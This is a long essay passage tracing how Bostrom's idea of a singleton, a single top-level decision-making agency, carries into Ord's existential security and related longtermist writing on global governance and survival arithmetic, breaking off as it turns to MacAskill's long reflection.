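# From the Singleton to Viatopia: Global Coordination in Later Longtermist Writing

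## What a singleton is, and what would count as giving it up

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It developed alongside research on existential risk, meaning any risk of human extinction or of some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Beard and Torres count three waves of this research in their short history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. The early writers had a transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook. They hoped technology would carry humanity beyond its biological limits, and worried about what might go wrong on the way. A later wave came out of longtermism and has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good.

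The idea of a "singleton", very roughly a world with one decision-maker at the top, comes from the early writing. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two leading longtermist philosophers, inherited it. They mostly prefer other terms, such as existential security (a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low) or the long reflection (a proposed period of safety for working out what is of value before anyone takes irreversible steps). It is less clear whether they have given up the idea itself.

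The idea of a singleton is Nick Bostrom's, and so, to a large extent, is the idea of existential risk. Bostrom was then a philosopher at Oxford. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorted dangers by scope, from personal to global, and by intensity, from endurable to terminal, to separate the worst from the merely terrible. An existential risk is both global and terminal. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. If the same empire had the means to last forever, it would be an existential catastrophe, even though the species survived. Bostrom therefore saw from the start that a government could be an existential catastrophe as well as a defense against one.

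### One agency at the highest level

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition requires only the ability to do these things, so an agency that could tax everyone but chose not to would still qualify.

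The size of the domain matters too. A government over the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were within reach. The universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine, i.e. a benevolent AI far more capable than the best humans, would be one if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. A "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence, would be one once it had taken over the world. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) had already given a stable alliance of leading powers as an example.

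Other examples involve no government, machine or ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept basically the same values, Bostrom would count those values and everyone who holds them as an "agency" in a broad sense, and therefore as a singleton. Another example is a moral code that requires its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow the code and can monitor one another well enough, outsiders do better by joining, until everyone has joined. The code would be a singleton if it prescribed enough to coordinate the behavior of world society toward common goals.

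World government in the ordinary sense is one type of singleton among many. According to Bostrom, all types can solve global coordination problems, cases in which everyone would gain if all acted together but each has reason to act alone. A singleton "need not be monolithic", he writes. It could contain many independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. If it were a superintelligent machine, they might hardly notice it from day to day, because it could limit itself to enforcing a few background conditions such as security. Rigidity and micro-management are typical of large human bureaucracies, but only some singletons would have these traits. Bostrom also pointed out in 2004 that a singleton would not have to forbid experiments, because it could wait and step in later if one turned malignant.

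This breadth causes some trouble because the definition, which rests on two powers, and the summary, which rests on one property, do not cover quite the same cases. A dictatorship with total surveillance clearly has both powers. A world that merely happens to agree can coordinate while the agreement lasts, but it is hard to see what would protect the agreement if one culture stopped agreeing. The 2004 paper addresses this problem for moral codes by requiring the code to include provisions for its own stability and enforcement, but Bostrom attached no such condition to converged values.

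Later writers tend to favor the looser reading. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on singletons, writes that humanity need only behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as one, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). On that reading, a great many well-run worlds would qualify, so it would be very hard for a writer to give up the singleton.

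### The coordination argument

Bostrom's case for wanting a singleton is that some coordination problems are grave enough to shape humanity's whole future, that a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve them, and that a good singleton could. This is a reason to favor the development of a good singleton, but it doesn't establish that anyone should try to build one.

Arms races are the most familiar of the grave problems. They are costly even when they don't lead to war, and with future weapons they could end in extinction. In 2002 Bostrom reported an argument about molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials to atomic precision. The argument was that rivals who had it would face a dominant incentive to keep arming and, in a crisis, to strike first, and that both incentives would be stronger than with nuclear weapons. Foreseeing such a race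 might not prevent it, since people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it happened anyway.

The stranger case is a race for space, which the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modeled in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In his model, "seeds" settle the surroundings of one star, grow into colonies and send new seeds toward the next. If nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled territory, only the colonists whose strategies give the highest sustainable average speed will stay near the front, and the preferences of the others will stop mattering there. Bostrom took the model to predict that, without a singleton, colonists would burn up resources that could have served better purposes. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) likewise makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

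However, the prediction depends on how far colonists travel in each hop. *Space races*, a later paper on fast settlement, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If settlers can cross very long distances at once, there are few generations, and competition inside the expanding civilization might favor different strategies. This makes the problem seem less inevitable but does not remove it.

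Bostrom argues hardest for a singleton when he discusses harmful evolutionary pressure. In *The Future of Human Evolution* he attacks the "Panglossian view", the assumption that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has so far. He imagines that people can upload their minds to computers and copy them at will. Some uploads begin to outsource their arithmetic, then their language, and finally their decisions to specialized modules. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient and are outcompeted, and in the end a rich, intricate society may contain nobody who is conscious. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery, because play, art and friendship no longer give them a competitive advantage.

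Population growth would make this competition fierce. Copied uploads don't have to grow up, so their population could double in days. Bostrom estimates that colonists spreading in every direction at the speed of light would add resources only at a rate of about *t*², while an unchecked population of copies grows like *e*ᵗ. Average income then falls toward subsistence, leaving no spare resources for hobbies.

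There are two possible remedies. The first is to prevent the joyless types from ever arising. Bostrom thinks this is hopeless as a general policy, because such types can emerge from ordinary growth and learning, and some people alive today would happily choose that life if it gave them more copies of themselves. The second is to change which types do well, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing the kinds of mind that people value. The market alone would probably not do this, because property rights may fail against much stronger competitors, values may drift over time, and the survival of happy minds in the far future is a public good that each person would rather let others pay for.

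But a country that taxes and subsidizes in this way becomes less productive than a neighbor that does not. Selection then acts among countries, and the kinder country shrinks, abandons the policy or disappears. It may even abandon the policy early, if its leaders foresee this. Only an agency without outside competitors escapes this pressure. Here Bostrom drops the "may" of the coordination argument and says that only a singleton could sustain such a policy. The argument depends, though, on the assumption that future competition would favor the joyless types, and he says there is no strong reason for or against that assumption.

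The 2006 note also lists extreme inequality as a problem. A state, an elite or a single person might gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, which later writers call a decisive strategic advantage, and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Whoever did so might become a singleton in the process. Bostrom answers that an earlier singleton could have shared the benefits more fairly.

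Of the three premises, the argument depends most on the one about independent powers, which holds much better for some problems than for others. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom explains that treaties may fail because strategic bargaining can make it infeasible to buy off every irresponsible party, even where all would be better off if all signed. But he concedes that imperfectly enforced regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals. Independent powers can manage problems of this kind, where a little cheating does only a little harm. The case for an agency over everyone comes from problems where even a single breach could be terminal, as with a destructive nanobot that copies itself in the wild.

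The premise that a good singleton could solve these problems is close to true by definition, because Bostrom defines a singleton by its ability to solve them. A world dictatorship would also have that ability. The difficulty is in saying what would make a singleton good and how the world could reach one.

### The objections, and the forecast

Bostrom raises the main objections himself. States can go bad too, but if a singleton goes bad, so does a whole civilization. In a divided world, a state that stagnates or ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors, and other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people can leave, inventions can arrive from elsewhere, and reformers can point to better societies. A bad singleton would have none of these correctives. A good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself to reduce the risk, but this depends on the singleton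 being good, which is in doubt.

He also mentions more ordinary disadvantages, such as extra layers of bureaucracy, and the dangers of the transition. Trying to create a singleton by force could be disastrous if its opponents have real power, and so could some attempts to prevent one. Finally, a singleton with good enough surveillance, mind control and other security technology might block every internal challenge and be "perpetually stable". This would be the extreme form of its power to prevent threats to its own supremacy. That power lets a singleton keep an arms race from restarting, but it also makes the singleton's mistakes hard to undo.

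He recognized this early. The 2002 paper lists among the existential risks a misguided world government, which could permanently halt humanity's development, and, separately, a repressive global regime that would realize only a small part of what was possible. The 2004 paper ends by warning that creating a singleton may lower some risks while raising the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent.

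Bostrom also forecasts, in his "singleton hypothesis", that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, a claim readers can easily mistake for advocacy. He calls its truth an open question but thinks it "more likely true than not". His main evidence is a trend toward larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international bodies. Surveillance, lie detection and artificial intelligence might advance the trend. So might a catastrophe, since the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. Cryptography works against it, at least for singletons that depend on strong central control. He also allows that "enlightened resistance" could make a singleton less likely if its harms outweigh its benefits, which fits a forecast better than advocacy. Extrapolating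 from a ten-thousand-year trend gives only weak evidence, and no step in the sequence so far has removed all outside competitors, as forming a singleton would require.

Bostrom's actual recommendations were more modest in form, though not mild. In 2002 he called for an international framework to share the costs of reducing existential risk, a gradual shift from national strength toward an integrated international security system, and a readiness to take preemptive action as a last resort. His example is a leading laboratory that has just built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, with other laboratories close behind and no defense in sight. Most nations agree to controls, but a few refuse, and if persuasion fails the coalition must use force or threaten it. The coalition thus binds every nation on this one matter, although the example involves no world government and does not use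 the word "singleton". In 2004 Bostrom wrote that even if nothing but a singleton could prevent the catastrophe, which policies to promote now is a separate question.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom returned to the subject in 2019 with *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, or beneficial, and the rest some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck.

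The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of a "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
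- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He deliberately sets this bar well below existential catastrophe because he is asking what would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

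Black balls come in several kinds. In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and a few hundred people out of millions do. In "safe first strike", a handful of powerful states have strong reasons to attack first. In "worse global warming", many people each do a little damage for profit, and the combined damage is ruinous. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment accidentally destroys the planet. Better coordination alone would not have prevented this last disaster, because even well-coordinated actors would have run the experiment, given what they knew.

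Bostrom considers four ways of making such a world safe. Stopping technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe, and slowing only the dangerous branches gains time. Changing people's motives reduces the risk from easy mass destruction surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many willing destroyers a given technology would need, and Bostrom treats that number as about equally likely to fall in any of several orders of magnitude. Halving the pool of willing destroyers shrinks it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the risk falls by 5 to 10 percent, which is the reduction he gives.

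That leaves preventive policing and global governance. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" for the policing, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software reads the feed, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. But surveillance at home does not address a state's own incentive to strike first. That would take an institution that can forbid the weapon to all states, inspect them as intrusively as necessary, and perhaps hold an arsenal of its own to use against anyone who breaks the ban. A pathogen that lets a single person kill billions would require both policing and global governance, since one state that declined to watch its citizens would endanger everybody.

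Bostrom doubts that the world could wait until a black ball comes into view and then act. Decades of effort have brought only limited nuclear disarmament, even though the arsenals cost more than ten trillion dollars and everyone accepted that the threat was real. Negotiation takes years, a hold-out can stall it, and by the time one reluctant nation agrees, another may have changed its mind. In a note, he acknowledges the counterexample of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. The protocol fits the earlier pattern, in which states can handle a problem by agreement if some cheating would not ruin the result.

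Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it gives only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and governance, which other considerations may outweigh. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He describes the downsides, including a world order with a single point of failure, but does not judge whether they outweigh the benefits.

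Readers have interpreted this differently. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post that restates the idea as an argument with three premises, stresses that Bostrom presents a hypothesis. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treats him as arguing for the measures. The policy summary at the start of his paper gives that reading some support, since it states without qualification that a general capacity to deal with black balls that put mass destruction in anyone's hands "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Even there, surveillance is a requirement for one particular kind of protection, and he does not say that the protection is worth its drawbacks. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, disputes the substance, doubting that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warning against relying too much on governance.

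By 2019, Bostrom was writing of "global governance" and a "unipolar world order" instead of a singleton, and the institution he described was narrower. It must reliably settle disputes that could devastate civilization, but it need not make states cooperate on anything else. It does not have to be a world government. For the purposes of the hypothesis, a single superpower would suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on other states in an emergency. Whatever form the institution takes, no state may stay outside it when the stakes are highest.

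### Four questions and three verdicts

Whether a later writer has given up the singleton depends on what is essential to one, and Bostrom left that a little loose. Four questions make it tighter:

1. Must some agency be able to bind every actor, including those who never agreed?
2. Can it stop rivals from arising?
3. How many decide at the top?
4. Can anyone revise the arrangement, or end it?

The questions about binding and rivals restate Bostrom's two powers, and their answers determine whether a singleton exists. A world republic with a billion voters is a singleton if their votes feed into one decision that binds everybody, while two sovereign blocs are not. The question about revision has no counterpart in his definition but comes from his objections. A humane singleton and a nightmarish one differ most on this question. A world authority that must dissolve after twenty years is still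 a singleton until then if it has both powers.

These questions set a stricter standard than Bostrom's on one point. A self-enforcing moral code counts as binding because refusing it carries a penalty, but even universal agreement does not count if anyone can drop out without penalty. Without this restriction, every harmonious world would be a singleton, and the question of who abandoned the idea would have no interesting answer.

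Three verdicts are then possible. A text *retreats* if it drops the need for an agency that can bind everyone. It *reframes* if it keeps the need but changes the agency's form, for example from a permanent government to a temporary coalition, or from general authority to authority over a few weapons. The verdict is *implicit retention* if the text's aims require such an agency but it does not say so. This last verdict is the easiest to abuse, since a critic can read a hidden world government into almost any text. It should apply only when the stated aim would fail if a single capable actor stayed out, and the text offers no other way to deal with that actor, such as a defensive technology that makes it harmless.

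An author has retreated from the singleton if they propose a voluntary treaty in which states promise to give up some dangerous line of research and may leave on a year's notice, and are content with what it can achieve. Under such a treaty, nobody can bind a state that never signed or has left, or stop it from outgrowing the members. Each state remains a separate decision-maker at the highest level, and the treaty is about as easy to end as any arrangement could be.

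If the same author adds that one breach anywhere would kill everyone, the same treaty is no longer enough, because someone must be able to stop a state that withdraws. Unless the author offers another defense, the verdict becomes implicit retention. If the author gives the members a joint inspectorate with the power to compel outsiders, as Bostrom's coalition of 2002 would compel nations that refuse controls on assemblers, the verdict becomes reframing. The loose treaty may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but an author who offers only that treaty against a nanobot that copies itself in the wild has not said who would deal with the first state to withdraw.

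## Existential security: keeping risk low without naming a world government

Toby Ord addresses the same dangers by describing the condition the world should reach, and leaves largely open which institutions would keep it there. He calls this condition existential security and defines it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the passages of *The Precipice* that explain it. Reaching existential security is the first phase of Ord's strategy for humanity, followed by the long reflection and then the achievement of humanity's potential.

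MacAskill had used the phrase "existential security" in a 2018 interview to mean a position where extinction risk is more or less zero. Ord rejects zero as an impossible target and thinks aiming for it may backfire. In security studies, the phrase follows Nathan Sears's usage and means a security policy built around humanity's survival, as national security is built around the state's. Lewis-Jones (2025) uses it this way when writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*.

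Ord divides the task in two. "Preserving" humanity's potential means getting out of immediate danger by working on the most pressing risks and making near-term changes to norms and institutions. "Protecting" it means establishing lasting safeguards that make failure almost impossible over the long run. He compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to ensuring that fire never again poses a serious threat. It is enough for humanity to reliably take new risks seriously when they appear and either manage or avoid them, without foreseeing them all now. People can work on both parts at once, but protecting is much harder, mostly for arithmetical reasons.

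### Three thousand centuries

Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. He told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that a period this dangerous can last only a handful of centuries. Humanity will either lower the risk or eventually suffer such a catastrophe. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 16 percent.

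If the risk per century is *r* and never changes, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᴺ, which for small *r* is close to *e*⁻ʳᴺ. In his contribution to the UN Development Programme's 2022 report, Ord considers a span of 3,000 centuries, roughly how long our species has existed. He gives results for risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the other two rows follow from the same formula.

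| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 3,000 centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 12 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 97% |

Even cutting the risk from one in six to 1 in 1,000 would leave humanity with only about one chance in twenty of lasting that long. Meeting the target of 1 in 100,000 may also require reducing natural risks. Ord argues from our long survival that all natural risks together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, can't be much above 1 in 10,000 per century. If they are anywhere near that ceiling, eliminating every human-made risk would not be enough to meet the target.

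The risk need not stay constant, however. In *The Precipice*, Ord supposes that it starts at 1 percent per century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is then about 90 percent, because the risks across all centuries add up to only about 10 percent. But the risk has to fall quickly. If it fell by only a hundredth each century, the chance would be about 37 percent.

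Ord thinks it may be easier than it sounds to keep lowering the risk. Better understanding of the risks, or an institution that manages them, reduces the danger in many centuries at once, and humanity may run out of new technologies that can threaten everyone. The forum post adds that the risk could also stop falling if it levelled off low enough. At 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total over a trillion years would be about 1 percent. Either way, Ord says, humanity has a risk budget for its whole future, and later generations cannot restore what an earlier one uses.

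The formula also shows the effect of a lapse. Suppose humanity holds the risk at 1 in 100,000 for all 3,000 centuries except three, in which the safeguards fail and the risk returns to one in six. The chance of survival drops from 97 percent to 56 percent. Those three centuries reduce it far more than the other 2,997 combined. An arrangement that worked perfectly for two hundred years would have lasted longer than nearly every written constitution now in force, but it would have covered less than a thousandth of the 3,000 centuries.

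### Foresight, sovereignty and a constitution

In his 2022 contribution, Ord writes that institutions would need foresight, a high degree of trust and a strong ability to coordinate in order to keep existential risk low. States would have to sacrifice some sovereignty. The buy-in would have to last, and he suggests something like a constitution for humanity.

Foresight is on the list because humanity cannot learn to avoid existential catastrophe by trial and error. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that political will for reform usually comes from a failure people can see and remember, but nobody gets to learn from an existential catastrophe. Lasting buy-in is on the list because a later generation that drops an earlier one's safeguard causes the kind of lapse just described. The sacrifice of sovereignty is the item closest to Bostrom's view. A state that has given up sovereignty over engineered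 pathogens, for example, can no longer decide alone what its laboratories may make.

Present institutions are nowhere near this. Wiblin and his co-hosts, citing Ord's book, noted that the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees in 2020 and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. Ord's suggestions for reform are fairly mild. He proposed to Fitch that ombudspersons might represent future generations, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords, and said that it "remains to be seen" which institutional changes would help most.

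According to *Existential Risk to the Future of Humanity*, a review whose author also wrote *The Earth Constitution Solution* (2021), Ord calls world government a slippery idea and warns of tyranny. The reviewer wants much more radical change than Ord recommends. But "slippery" seems fair, because people use "world government" for both a council with the right to inspect laboratories and a single state with a single army, so an argument for the council is easily mistaken for an argument for the state.

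The warning about tyranny follows from how Ord defines his terms. In *The Precipice* (2020), an existential catastrophe is any event that locks humanity into a bad set of futures. This includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives in a terrible form that it can't escape. Ord's example to Fitch was a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has gained global power. A global authority that prevented every pandemic and every war, and then became such a regime, would therefore have failed to provide existential security. Ord also thinks that institutions that must never fail even once may overreach in the name of protection, and so reduce humanity's potential without anyone noticing.

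The constitution has to hold for an extraordinarily long time, or the risk comes back, but a bad constitution that lasted that long would itself be a catastrophe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time, with no competing states and with AI to help entrench it, so its design would be enormously important. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet", since there would be nowhere else to go. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on advanced AI, lists among its unsolved questions how the world could reach a state with no significant yearly risk of extinction and how it could avoid lock-in or authoritarianism.

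A constitution can partly separate its central prohibition from the choice of who governs by making the prohibition very hard to repeal and leaving everything else open to amendment. That would help only if the prohibition were narrow and its enforcers could be removed, and Ord's list doesn't settle either point.

### The perspective of humanity

Ord also asks readers to take what he calls the perspective of humanity, which means thinking of humanity as a single group agent and considering what it ought to do. He told Fitch that people already ask what they, their country and everyone alive today should do. He wants them also to ask how a wiser humanity would act if it took into account all past, present and future generations.

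Taking humanity's perspective rather than one country's can change which risks seem worth taking. For example, a government might be able to gain a decisive military advantage by accepting a 1 in 1,000 risk of human extinction. If it counts only its own citizens, the gamble may look acceptable. But those citizens may be 4 percent of the people alive and a tiny fraction of those who might ever live. From humanity's perspective the gamble is reckless, because almost all of the loss would fall on people who get none of the advantage.

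Ord describes this perspective as a way of deliberating, which does not require an institution. A voter can ask what her country should do without being its president, and she can ask what humanity should do without supposing that anyone is in charge of it. As discussed in the previous section, universal agreement does not count as a singleton if anyone can drop out without penalty. A world full of people who had adopted this perspective would therefore not be a singleton, although they would coordinate very well until someone dropped out.

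But a group agent can carry out its decisions, and humanity currently can't. Imagining humanity as an agent assumes that the coordination problem is already solved, which is what Bostrom relied on the singleton to do. This perspective can show that humanity should keep to a strict risk budget, but it leaves open what happens when one state exceeds it. It leads to a demand for institutions only when combined with the arithmetic, because keeping risk at 1 in 100,000 per century leaves very little room for a state that reaches a different conclusion.

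### Would a world system of governance arrive anyway?

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, draw on theories of international relations to argue that nobody may have to design the institution, because history is already heading toward it. They defend the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which extinction risk is unusually high now, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then fall permanently to a very low level. Ord's view depends on a similar assumption. If the risk never falls, humanity has a short future whatever anyone does today, and preventing a catastrophe this century saves far less than longtermists suppose. In 2023, the philosopher David Thorstad complained that hardly anyone had argued for this fall in risk, beyond vague appeals to growing wisdom.

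Jebari and Adler's "world system of governance" is a set of global institutions that significantly reduces the risk of war between states, has what its members see as legitimate authority over disputes, and makes cooperation much easier. The term covers everything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a world state with a monopoly on force. They regard these as quite similar in terms of extinction risk.

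They expect such a system to reduce the risk in several ways. It would make war between great powers less likely, and only a war of that size would use enough nuclear weapons to threaten extinction. It would also ease rivalry short of war, the kind under which the Soviet Union built a bioweapons program that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox and that accidentally released anthrax in 1979. A common authority could tax or sanction free riders. It would also create trust, without which some protective technologies are dangerous. Carl Sagan argued, for example, that a system for deflecting asteroids would *increase* the risk of extinction in a world without institutions to foster trust.

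As for why the system should emerge, they draw on three schools of thought:

- Realists hold that states in a world without a common authority must put security first. After 1945 some of them, the "nuclear one-worlders", concluded that nuclear weapons had made this arrangement untenable, since even a small state could now destroy a large one. James Burnham expected either the destruction of civilization or a world empire with a monopoly on the bomb.
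- Constructivists explain what states do by shared ideas such as honor and recognition. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want others to recognize them as equals, and that unequal recognition is unstable, because the inferior party struggles against it and the superior party gets little from the respect of someone it looks down on. States can come to recognize one another voluntarily, but a state can still opt out. Only a world state can make recognition a right, and Wendt guesses that one will exist within about 200 years.
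- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war becomes practically impossible, as in the European Union. Their end point is a dense union of states with no world state above it.

The three rival theories point the same way but to different systems, which weakens their combined support. Wendt holds that anything short of a world state will eventually break down, including the liberals' union, while the liberals' view implies that a world state is unnecessary. Jebari and Adler remain agnostic about which version will arrive, but they argue that the system would last by citing each school's confidence in its own version. That doesn't justify confidence in the system in general. Daniel Deudney, the realist they rely on most, believes his version would be stable as long as Earth is the only geopolitical actor. That condition may not hold for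 3,000 centuries, which leaves a great deal of time for humanity to settle other stars, as Ord hopes it will.

The claim that the system would cut the risk is safer, in part because it is partly true by definition, much as Bostrom's singleton solves coordination problems by definition. The size of the cut is harder to establish. Thorstad had considered world unity and found its effect too small. He argued that a government that cares only for its own citizens already has some reason to prevent extinction, and since the United States has 4.2 percent of the world's people, a world government would have only about twenty times as much reason as the American one. Jebari and Adler reply that a world system would reduce risk mainly by removing arms races and mistrust, whatever its leaders cared about. This seems right, but they give no figure to replace his, and they concede that the amount is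 difficult to predict.

Cutting the risk twentyfold, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 120 per century, would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years from 16 to 92 percent. Its chance of surviving 3,000 centuries would still be practically nil. Ord told Fitch that ruling out great-power war might remove a tenth of this century's risk, lowering it from about 17 percent to 15. Most of the benefit would have to come from better control of technology, and a system that only keeps the peace between states would not be enough for that. Jebari and Adler think terrorists are unlikely to cause extinction-scale destruction. Ord is less sure, and mentions cults that might try to engineer a pathogen to kill everyone, though with far fewer resources than a military has.

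The forecast is also open to doubt. John Mearsheimer, another realist, argues that institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and can't override them, and that oceans stop any one power from dominating the globe. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans with nuclear-powered fleets, drones and cyber warfare. They leave the liberals to answer the point about institutions, although it is the more damaging objection. They extrapolate the timing from half a century of growth in international institutions and in trade, which rose from about 25 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022. Lewis-Jones, writing in the same year, sees renewed rivalry among the great powers, and cites a war game of a conflict over Taiwan in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange. Even if Wendt's 200 years is correct, an existential risk of one in six per century gives humanity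 only about a 69 percent chance of surviving that long.

Jebari and Adler conclude that the centuries and perhaps millennia after the time of perils are likely to be survivable, which falls well short of existential security.

### Several powers instead of one

Keeping existential risk low might not require a unified world. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what could stop competition from pushing the world toward a future almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could in principle do this, but so could strong coordination among several powers or a strong advantage for defense over attack. Assadi writes about competitive pressure in general, but the same options apply to much of existential risk, since arms races are a form of that pressure.

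Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to coordinate through "common security", an idea that goes back to the Palme Commission of 1982. States would seek security together with their adversaries, rather than against them through deterrence, which accepts a standing chance of mutual destruction. He says this will happen only if states come to see humanity's survival as part of their own national interest. National interest could plausibly sustain such coordination in the near future, since the powers that signed the Cold War's nuclear treaties did not have to like one another. It is a much weaker basis over Ord's span, because a power can leave when its idea of its interest changes, and the calculation above allows for very few centuries in which that happens.

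Deudney's proposal is sturdier. He opposes a centralized world state and wants to disperse control of nuclear weapons, so that nobody could use them without the agreement of several separate authorities. Demobilizing the weapons and slowing their use would give everyone time to object. Because there would be no single ruler who could turn tyrant, the proposal answers Ord's worry about a world in chains better than most alternatives. But every state, including the strongest, would depend on the arrangement for its security. Power would be plural only in the sense that several authorities shared control of the weapons, and they would share it within a single system that no state could stand outside.

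States could safely act independently only if defense had a strong advantage over attack. If vaccines and filters could stop any engineered pathogen, it would not much matter who refused to sign the treaty. But nobody can guarantee that technology will develop this way, and a defense against pathogens would not protect against the next dangerous invention. Several independent powers could plausibly reduce the risk from one in six, which Ord calls preserving humanity's potential, but it is much harder to see how they could protect that potential for 3,000 centuries without either very favorable technology or a common rule that none of them can leave.

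### Whom the constitution would bind

The definition of existential security does not mention a governing body, and a world with good enough defenses would satisfy it. Ord's list of institutional requirements goes further, because states that give up sovereignty under a constitution for humanity are subject to an authority that can bind them, at least where one of them could endanger everyone. Ord asks for lasting buy-in, so he evidently hopes that this authority will rest on consent. But if a state withdrew its consent and began work on a lethal pathogen, a constitution that allowed it to continue would not keep the risk at 1 in 100,000.

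Bostrom's other power, the ability to prevent rivals, appears in a weaker form. The constitution would have to stop anyone from becoming strong enough to bring the danger back, but it would not need to prevent other kinds of rivalry, and states could still compete in trade, culture and most of politics. Ord does not specify how many would make the top-level decisions, and a federation or a council of states would fit his list as well as a single parliament. Since he counts a locked-in oppressive order as an existential catastrophe, people must be able to revise the arrangement, but not to end it casually.

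Ord reframes the singleton. He keeps the need for something that can bind everyone, but narrows its purpose from general supremacy to preventing existential catastrophe. He says openly that sovereignty must give way, so this isn't implicit retention. The best evidence for a retreat is what he has promoted. He co-wrote the policy brief *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023), and a declaration by itself compels no state to act. But governments might take that step now, and Bostrom too had treated the policies worth promoting today as a separate question from what the world would need in the end.

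## The long reflection, and who would enforce the wait

Once humanity reaches existential security, Ord wants it to pause for a "long reflection" before doing anything large and permanent. Maintaining this pause is harder to coordinate than keeping risk low. Almost everyone wants to stop a laboratory from releasing a lethal pathogen, but a group that sets off to settle another star may believe it is doing something wonderful, and many of the people it leaves behind may agree.

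### From a million years to many centuries

MacAskill set out the idea in a January 2018 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. He was looking for a goal that people with very different values could all support. He proposed that humanity first reduce extinction risk to almost nothing and gain far more knowledge and technological power. Perhaps ten billion people would then spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable, without moving to the stars or committing civilization to one plan. He compared this to thinking before choosing a career, and likened tens of thousands of years of humanity's future to a few minutes of a person's life.

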